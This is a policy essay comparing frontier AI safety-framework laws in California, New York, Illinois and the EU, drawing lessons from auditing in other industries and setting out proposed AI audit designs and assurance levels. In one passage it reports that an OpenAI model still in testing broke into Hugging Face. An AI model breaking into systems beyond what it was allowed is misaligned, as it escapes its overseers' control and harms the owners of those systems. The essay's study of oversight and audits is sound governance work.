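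Illinois has the same maximum penalties as New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its whistleblower section largely copies California's but leaves out the clauses on legal fees, court orders and the burden of proof. Retaliation is also missing from the list of violations that carry a civil penalty, so an employee who faced retaliation would have to rely on the state's separate Whistleblower Act.

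### How European regulators can object

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance by other appropriate methods.

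A signatory commits to having a "state-of-the-art" SDF and keeping it that way. It must set out and justify its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and describe the safeguards it would need at each level of risk. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. These estimates could help outsiders interpret later revisions. For example, if a company had predicted that it would reach a threshold in March and then rewrote its SDF that month, it could hardly claim that it was responding to a surprise.

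When a signatory updates its SDF, it must record how and why the SDF changed, with a version number and a date. It must also give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, unredacted access to the updated version within five business days. At least once a year, the signatory must assess whether its SDF is still adequate and whether it has followed the SDF, including any breaches and the reasons for them.

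In the example, a signatory would have to argue that an SDF with optional outside testing was still state of the art. Before releasing the model, it would also have to conclude that the model's risks were acceptable. The Code requires a signatory to confirm its SDF at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. If this applies to amendments, which the wording leaves unclear, changing the rule on March 1 would have been too late for a release the next day.

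The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand documents. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that the developer add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

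However, a regulator can't order a company to restore its old SDF just because the new one is weaker. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk, so it has to investigate the model and make a case about the danger. This is slower than comparing two versions of a document, but it also makes it harder for a developer to avoid safeguards by changing the wording.

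Article 93 also comes closer than any other provision in these laws to making a voluntary promise binding. If a developer offers to adopt certain safeguards during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make those commitments binding, and the developer could then no longer drop them on its own. But the developer chooses what to offer, and the Commission may declare when it accepts that there are no further grounds for action. A weak settlement could therefore protect the company more than the public.

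The "state-of-the-art" standard depends partly on what the industry does, so if the leading developers all stopped using outside testers, a regulator would find it harder to argue that good practice required them. The Commission would also need enough skilled staff to challenge companies that know their models far better than it does.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
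|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDF duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Changing the SDF | Publish and justify within 30 days | Same | Same | Record how and why; AI Office gets full text within five business days |
| Independent audit of compliance | No | No | Yearly | No general yearly audit; Commission can appoint experts |
| Can a regulator contest adequacy? | Only if the SDF omits a required subject | Same, but can add reporting rules | Same as California | Yes, including by evaluating the model |
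| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Why companies keep two sets of documents

A company that can be fined for breaking its SDF has a reason to put less in it. That may be one reason Anthropic and OpenAI keep the RSP and the Preparedness Framework separate from the documents they wrote for regulators, the Frontier Compliance Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework.

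A company also has practical reasons to write a separate document. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher bar for severe harm than SB 53 does, so a company that used only OpenAI's bar would miss risks that California requires it to address. A separate document also lets a company respond to each legal requirement without rewriting its whole safety policy.

Keeping the voluntary policy separate may also let a company set more ambitious goals. Anthropic set a goal for finding jailbreaks that it wasn't sure it could meet. Its lawyers would probably have objected if missing that goal could have led to a lawsuit. It is better for a company to publish an ambitious goal it might miss than only goals it is certain to meet.

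But the company also decides which promises are legally binding. Suppose the developer in the example had put its promise of outside testing only in its voluntary policy. It could break the promise on March 1, delete it on March 2, and argue that it had never broken its legal SDF and didn't need to publish a justification within 30 days. OpenAI might be able to make the same arguments about its ban on live internet access during frontier training, which it announced in a blog post.

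SB 53 can plausibly be read either to cover the RSP or to exclude it. The law defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which is a fair description of the RSP. The attorney general could argue that a company can't take a document outside the law by calling it voluntary. The company would answer that the law requires it to have "a" framework, and that it has clearly identified which document that is.

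The ban on misleading statements is a safer basis for a case, because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If a company wrongly claims in a blog post that its monitoring is running, it may have broken the law. The ban is much harder to apply to a promise that the company meant at the time and later abandoned. Legislators could close this gap by extending the legal duties to every published safety policy, but companies might respond by publishing less.

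### Anthropic's case for a power to block releases

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, would make the wording of an SDF less important, because it combines mandatory testing with options for a government agency to block dangerous models. In the example, such an agency could stop the release on March 2 because the model was dangerous, even if the company had lawfully rewritten its SDF. The proposal goes well beyond SB 53, which Anthropic supported, and is closer to the ban that New York removed.

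The coalition that opposed New York's audits also warned about requiring developers to get approval before releasing or significantly updating a model. Delay is a real drawback, especially if the agency is short of staff and the model has valuable uses in medicine or security. Limiting the agency's approval power to the few most capable models would reduce this drawback but not remove it.

A harder problem is deciding who should bear the burden of proof. An agency, like the developers, would lack clear evidence that a model is dangerous or safe. If the agency had to prove danger before blocking a release, it might almost never act, but if the developer had to prove safety, the agency might block nearly every advanced model. Legislators would have to choose between these rules before the first disputed case, and their choice would probably affect developers more than the details of the tests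 would.

Anthropic's earlier objection to rigid government standards applies to a law that prescribes particular tests. It applies less to a law that specifies who decides and lets the agency update the methods, though the agency would then need considerable technical skill and might depend on the industry for it. A large developer may also benefit from rules that smaller rivals find expensive, which is a reason to check Anthropic's proposal carefully but not to reject it.

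A power to block releases can also come too late. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing, so blocking its release would not have prevented the breach. SB 53 at least requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use and to send the state regular summaries. To prevent this kind of accident, an agency would need some authority over training and internal use, which developers would probably resist more strongly than a check before release.

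### What federal preemption could undo

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. This is called preemption. Under one clause, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. New York's and Illinois's laws would be just as vulnerable to preemption, because leaving out such a clause doesn't protect a state's law from Congress.

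If Congress barred states from regulating frontier developers without setting federal rules, developers would no longer have to publish an SDF, follow it and justify changes under state law. They could keep their compliance documents online, but as voluntary policies. The EU's rules would still apply to models on the European market. Alternatively, Congress could set a national minimum and let states go further, or adopt a national standard stricter than SB 53. Preemption would weaken oversight only if the federal rules were weaker than the state rules they replaced.

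So far, supporters of preemption have had more success in the White House than in Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would still need a court ruling or an act of Congress to block one.

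Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's law in July 2026 despite what Levi and colleagues call "strong opposition by the Trump administration" to state laws regulating AI developers. At the signing, he said Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it doesn't displace the state laws.

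The states have also planned for possible federal rules. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act only if that standard required independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those the act requires.

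## Experiments and records from other industries

When Illinois's audit requirement begins in January 2028, large frontier developers will choose and pay their own auditors. Most audit markets work this way, which gives auditors a reason to please their clients. Researchers ran a randomised trial of a different arrangement in Gujarat, India, and other industries offer less controlled evidence on what makes outside checks work.

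### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for industrial plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the court barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports.

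The safeguards did little good. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the system produced unreliable information.

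Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new system on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They assigned 233 plants to it at random and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
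- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

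Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gases. The colleges found that 59 percent of the plants exceeded it. The auditors reported 73 percent of plants as just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but only 19 percent were in that range. The table shows the pattern for all pollutants, calculated from the trial's estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
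|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Share of violations missing from the auditors' reports | 65% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new system. The improvement therefore came from firms responding to the changed incentives, not from better auditors joining the trial.

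### From honest reports to cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. The effect fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

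The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator's habits probably explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a plant was over the limit by less than half, compared with more than 70 percent when a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

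The new system made auditors more honest, but the regulator's power to close a plant seems to be why honest audits had an effect. A large developer has much less to fear from Illinois's fines than a textile mill has from closure, although the published audit reports may add some pressure.

The trial tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but Duflo and colleagues didn't randomise that change separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If a regulator only raised the fee, auditors could keep the extra money without reporting more accurately, and if it only re-checked their work, plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. The trial lasted two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the re-checks might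 eventually start colluding with the auditors.

Re-checking was fairly easy in Gujarat because everyone measured the same pollutants with the same methods and compared the results with a numerical limit. Two honest AI evaluators could disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. An accuracy bonus might then reward auditors for guessing what the second reviewer would say, and discourage unusual tests that could find something new. Re-checks would suit a compliance review better, because a second auditor can confirm whether a developer ran the promised test on the promised model before the release.

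### Responsible Care and the missing inspector

The American chemical industry tried something closer to the voluntary SDF. Its reputation had collapsed in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

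The programme set areas for companies to work on but no targets. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but specified no amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the programme's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so by the time researchers examined the results.

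In 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies. They used the emissions that 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, had reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, rising to 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then scored each facility by how far its emissions differed from what its size and type of production would predict:

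**relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions**

Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began. They also tended to be larger and better known, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. From 1990 to 1996, their relative emissions improved more slowly than those of non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed them down.

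Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and they fell faster after Responsible Care began. But the acceleration came from non-members, while members improved no faster than they had before the programme. Without this comparison, someone looking at the industry total could easily have credited the programme. Similarly, if AI companies' safety practices improved after they published SDFs, this wouldn't show that the SDFs were responsible.

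The study has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. They may also have improved in ways that emissions data don't capture, such as preventing accidents.

King and Lenox think some companies may have joined Responsible Care to hide poor performance, since membership made it harder for outsiders to tell good performers from bad ones. They contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own safety body. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions administered by "informed outsiders". Responsible Care had neither sanctions nor outside checks, so the comparison can't show which would have helped more.

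Voluntary SDFs have much the same problem, and outsiders know less about the results. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims because federal law required facilities to report their emissions every year. AI developers publish system cards, but they choose many of the tests and change them between models, so nobody could do a comparable ten-year study.

Bad publicity did eventually help change Responsible Care. In 2002, the industry replied to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal government report credited the research with helping improve the programme. This is encouraging for the groups that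 score SDFs, but the chemical industry took more than a decade to reach that point, and AI developers would release many generations of models in that time.

### When self-policing companies follow through

Responsible Care's average result could hide companies that took their promises seriously. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, looked for the conditions under which companies do so. They examined whether commitments to self-regulate led to better compliance at a sample of American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003.

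Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to do so.

The finding about threats seems to conflict with the Gujarat trial, where punishment apparently mattered a great deal. But a company that makes a promise under threat from a regulator may mainly want the threat to go away, and one that volunteers may already intend to improve. The study can't fully separate these explanations, since nobody assigned the threats at random. Close surveillance also differs from a threat aimed at one company, because it continues after the company has made its promise.

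*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. It found this improvement among facilities with clean records, but no evidence of it among those with worse records. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of facilities that made the commitment. This is reasonable for facilities with good records, but it could be self-defeating for others, because scrutiny helps make companies follow through.

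An AI regulator could make the same mistake by being lenient with any developer that has an impressive SDF. It would do better to check whether the developer kept its earlier promises. Developers' records are short, but they already differ, and xAI's failure to publish a model card for Grok 4 is a reason to check more closely whether it keeps its next promise.

Most of the effect in these studies came from surveillance, which is probably easier to arrange for a handful of AI developers than for thousands of factories. Given the finding about competitors, an AI developer may also be more willing to keep a burdensome promise if it knows that a regulator is checking its rivals too.

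### Inspecting financial auditors after Enron

Enron, an American energy company that had hidden its debts, collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Until then, American audit firms had mostly reviewed one another's work. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit public companies, inspects audit firms and can fine them.

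Congress changed little else about the market, and companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. The reform therefore resembled the re-checks in Gujarat, but without the random assignment or the central fund.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) studied whether investors trusted company accounts more once inspections began. Suppose a company reports unexpectedly high profits that would raise its share price by 4 percent if everyone believed them. If investors think the figures are only half reliable, the price might rise by 2 percent. A stronger reaction to the same kind of news therefore suggests greater trust.

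The new regime took effect for companies at different times, depending on their auditor, the end of their financial year and the inspection schedule. Gipper and colleagues used these differences to separate the effect of oversight from other changes after Enron. They found that once the regime applied to a company, investors reacted more strongly to its earnings news and traded more when it filed its annual report.

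Investors can trust inaccurate accounts, but they had money at stake, and the staggered start makes it harder to attribute the result to a general recovery in confidence. The study suggests that a public body can make audits more credible by inspecting and punishing auditors, even when companies still choose and pay them. Adding such oversight would change Illinois's law much less than taking the choice of auditor away from developers.

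*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would need standards to inspect against. Accountants had decades of written rules by 2002, whereas AI evaluators are still working out which tests are informative. An inspector could already check whether an AI auditor had access to the right documents, kept proper records and reported all its findings. Judging whether the auditor was right about a model would be much harder. Share prices would also be a poor measure of success, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people other than investors.

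### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows some employees of aircraft manufacturers to make safety findings on its behalf. Boeing selected, managed and paid the employees who did this for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty data from a single sensor.

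The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the crashes in September 2020. It concluded that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest, and that some of the Boeing employees representing the FAA had failed to pass on important safety information. Boeing's own analysis had shown that a mistaken MCAS activation could be catastrophic if pilots took more than ten seconds to respond. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this analysis with the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of the responding employees who represented the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

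The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development and that key FAA certification engineers didn't know. AI developers can make the same mistake when they test one version of a model and then change it or give it access to new tools. An assessment made before such a change may not help much in judging the system people end up using.

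These findings come from investigations of a disaster, without a comparison group. The FAA had delegated some of its work for decades, while air travel became very safe. It also relied on Boeing's engineers because they knew the aircraft best. Some of the trouble came from within the FAA, where the committee described cases of managers overruling their own specialists after Boeing objected. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over who could act for it, and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with those people's work.

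Oversight in the Boeing case was weak because the checkers depended on the company for their careers and the FAA depended on the checkers for information. The employees who decide whether a frontier model has crossed a threshold are in a similar position. Boeing's representatives at least had a formal duty to the FAA, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership.

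### Few developers and fast-changing models

The table sets Illinois's audits beside the arrangements in other industries.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who re-checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody | The regulator, which distrusted the reports |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges | The regulator |
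| Responsible Care, to 1996 | The company checks itself | The company | Nobody | The trade association, which expelled no one |
| US company accounts after 2002 | The company | The company | A public board | The board can punish auditors |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA, in part | The FAA |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Nobody in particular | The state, with fines of up to $3 million |

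The Illinois law looks most like Gujarat's old system. Despite the law's rules on independence, a developer can still replace an auditor it dislikes, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to please the developer. The law would be stronger if a public body chose the auditor and paid it with the developer's money.

Assigning auditors at random is harder with so few developers. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas only a few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and some of them already work for the developers. A public body could still choose among these organisations. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as auditors of a frontier developer surely would.

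The small number of developers is also an advantage, because a regulator could afford to keep staff at each one permanently. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) points out that on-site reviews are already common in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

The speed of AI development is a more serious obstacle. A textile plant usually has much the same boilers from year to year, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A yearly audit could therefore be accurate and still give the public very little information about the model in use.

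Re-checking an old audit may be easier for AI than for pollution. The colleges in Gujarat had to measure whatever the plant was discharging days later, because the original wastewater had flowed away. An AI developer can save an exact copy of a model, along with its safeguards and test records, so a second team can repeat the test months later. The threat of such a re-check could keep auditors honest even after the model had gone out of use. The public would still need a new assessment whenever the developer made a major change.

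## Proposed designs for independent audits

An audit starts with a claim, such as a developer's statement that its new model can't give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. To test the claim, the auditor needs a standard and access to the evidence. The auditor then gives an opinion to people who can act on it. Auditors who use different standards can honestly reach opposite verdicts on the same release.

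### One release, two verdicts

Suppose a developer promises in its SDF to ask each new model 200 biology questions before release, and to add strict filters if the model gets at least 80 percent right. A new model gets 71 percent, so the developer releases it with ordinary filters.

A compliance reviewer reads the developer's logs. The developer passes if the logs show that staff gave the right questions to the right model before the release, scored the answers correctly and got the required signature.

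A substantive auditor gives the same model web search and several attempts at each question, as a real user would have, and the model scores 88 percent. The auditor then runs a trial in which novices use the model to plan a harmless experiment of similar difficulty, and most of them succeed. Nobody at the company can explain why the threshold is 80 percent. The developer fails the audit, although it did everything it had promised, because its SDF specified an easy test and an arbitrary threshold.

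| | Compliance review | Substantive audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The developer followed its SDF | The model doesn't give novices meaningful help |
| Standard | The SDF's own text | Criteria from law, industry practice and expert judgement |
| Access | Test logs, approvals, staff interviews | The model with and without filters, the developer's tests, computing power |
| Opinion | The developer complied | The safeguards are inadequate |
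| Who receives it | The board in full; the public in summary | The same, and sometimes a regulator in full |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own assessment, from robustness, in which they use their own methods. Outsiders who only re-ran the developer's biology test would have got 71 percent again.

Compliance checks also reward SDFs that are hard to violate, a criticism that *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* makes of New York's law. The paper adds that a developer can satisfy the law equally well with rigorous evaluators or "cursory tick-box consultants".

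Compliance reviews have the advantage that their findings are hard to dispute. A company can dismiss a substantive auditor's verdict as a difference of opinion, but it can't easily dismiss a reviewer's finding that it skipped a test.

### Options for a compliance review

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) set out how a developer could voluntarily commission a compliance review. They expect reviews to improve compliance partly because people tend to work more carefully when they know an audit is coming. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers.

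Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) rated low on AI expertise but highly on everything else. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have deep knowledge of frontier models but no experience of compliance reviews. Consultants, AI audit firms, security auditors and law firms fell in between. Lawyers can often keep what employees tell them confidential under attorney-client privilege, which encourages candour but could also help a company keep bad findings from the public. Homewood and colleagues favour pairing an accounting firm with specialists, though they warn that this can make it unclear who is responsible for the result.

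The reviewer could draw on four kinds of information:

- structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes;
- procedural, such as internal reports and approval emails;
- operational, such as staff interviews, meetings and message threads;
- technical, such as test results, system logs and the models themselves.

With only structural information, the reviewer in the example could confirm that the company had a testing policy and someone in charge of it, but probably not that anyone had run the test.

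The reviewer also needs a way to grade vague promises. One option is to break each promise into controls, which are specific measures that the company either has or hasn't put in place. For example, the controls for a promise to keep a safety case accurate after release might be assigning two named staff members to monitor it and reviewing the threats every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls. This makes grading much more consistent, but the company or a firm it hires would normally design the controls, and could choose ones that are easy to meet.

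Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluator | Big Four firm and several specialists |
| Information | Structural | Structural, procedural and staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Grading | Directly against the SDF | A few controls | Detailed controls |
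| Published | That a review happened | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect on releases | None | Delay until compliant in a few key areas | Delay until compliant in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the first two packages in their first review. The minimalist one would tell the public almost nothing. Even in the comprehensive one, the company chooses the key areas and may first decide which findings it agrees with. None of the packages ties reviews to releases. Homewood and colleagues point out that if reviews were tied to releases, employees who behave better around the time of a review would do so when it mattered most, but they also expect companies to resist the delays this could cause.

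### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which the auditor would verify a developer's safety and security claims, then judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

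The audit would also examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the developer. A company might have a well-protected public model and a more dangerous one in internal use. It might change a filter the day after the auditor leaves. Or it might secure its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

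No audit can rule out all of these errors, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit provides.

| Level | Time | Access | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models |
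| AAL-2 | Months | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff from across the company | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, staff and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
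| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor relies largely on what the company says, while an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, such as re-running a sample of the company's tests. Only auditors at the top two levels seriously look for deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, as a near-term goal, AAL-2 for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year and the higher levels possibly in 2027 with enough investment.

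The cost estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a large developer could not reasonably refuse an audit because of the price. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company covered by California's law about 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. The need to commit staff time and share confidential information is probably a bigger obstacle.

The auditor would choose its own methods and could widen its inquiry if it found something worrying. The company could correct factual errors in the draft, and its objections would be recorded. If the company refused access without good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it could not see. The final report would state the assurance level, the auditor's reasoning and anything left out.

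Brundage and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers should pay for public assessments of the quality of audits.
- Policymakers should set up a non-profit body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American financial auditors.
- The evaluation field should create an accreditation programme.
- Policymakers and developers should give careful auditors limited legal protection.
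- Governments should quickly settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies.
- Governments should require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence.
- Funders should invest in the technology that AAL-3 and AAL-4 need.
- The leading developers should start trying out those levels.

### Who chooses, pays and disciplines the auditor

Illinois's audit law and the White House accord both leave developers to hire their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for an auditor willing to accept a narrower job. They also want auditors' fees not to depend on their findings, but accept that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work from the company.

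Suppose a client is worth $5 million in future fees, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points. The auditor then loses $2 million on average by reporting honestly. If an oversight body re-checks one audit in five and catches every softened report it re-checks, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to outweigh that loss. A small evaluator couldn't pay such a fine, so the threat of losing its accreditation might work better. If someone other than the client chose the auditor, as in the Gujarat trial, most of the $2 million loss would disappear.

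Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry-wide levy as alternative sources of payment for audits. They don't recommend one, but call for progress on the question by the end of 2026. They see promise in insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. However, an insurer's losses usually stop at the policy limit, so it would have less incentive to assess the risk of the catastrophes that SDFs are meant to prevent. A levy collected and spent by a public body looks better for catastrophic risks, although the body would need enough expertise to choose good auditors.

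Repeat business is harder to avoid in a field with so few developers. Financial auditors commonly treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees as a threat to their independence. An AI auditor whose only clients were the accord's six signatories, all paying the same fee, would get almost 17 percent of its income from each. It would need at least one more client of the same size to meet the 15 percent limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work. They also want the lead auditor at AAL-3 to stay for several years, which would give it time to become too friendly with the developer it audits.

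Many of the people best qualified to audit frontier developers have worked for one or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, though someone who had recently left a developer could still fill a narrow technical role on the audit team.

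Auditors can also have a conflict of interest if they sell other services to the company they audit. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then audits them. Homewood and colleagues advise developers to choose reviewers who don't sell them consulting or model evaluations. This advice is sound, but it could rule out some of the specialist evaluators they recommend pairing with accountants.

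Liability for careless reports gives auditors a reason to be careful, but an auditor that could face a ruinous lawsuit may refuse to examine the riskiest models. A developer might also sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practices, but warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when something goes wrong.

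Accreditation would set minimum qualifications, with separate endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity. The White House accord doesn't include accreditation, and Desai points out that it doesn't define what independence requires. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both commentators work in the audit business, and several contributors to the January 2026 proposal work for organisations that could perform these audits. They would benefit from more demand for audits, though stricter entry rules would restrict some of them.

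### Scarce auditors, unsettled standards, leaks and false comfort

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, many of them for governments. They think the field could still cover most developers at the lower levels, and propose recruiting academics and combining specialists from different firms. A rough calculation supports this. If an AAL-2 audit took 15 people six months, auditing six developers once a year would take the equivalent of 45 full-time staff. Permanent teams of 30 at each of the six would take 180 people, much of the existing workforce. The shortage is therefore a good reason not to require AAL-3 everywhere soon, but it is not a good reason to forgo yearly audits of the largest companies.

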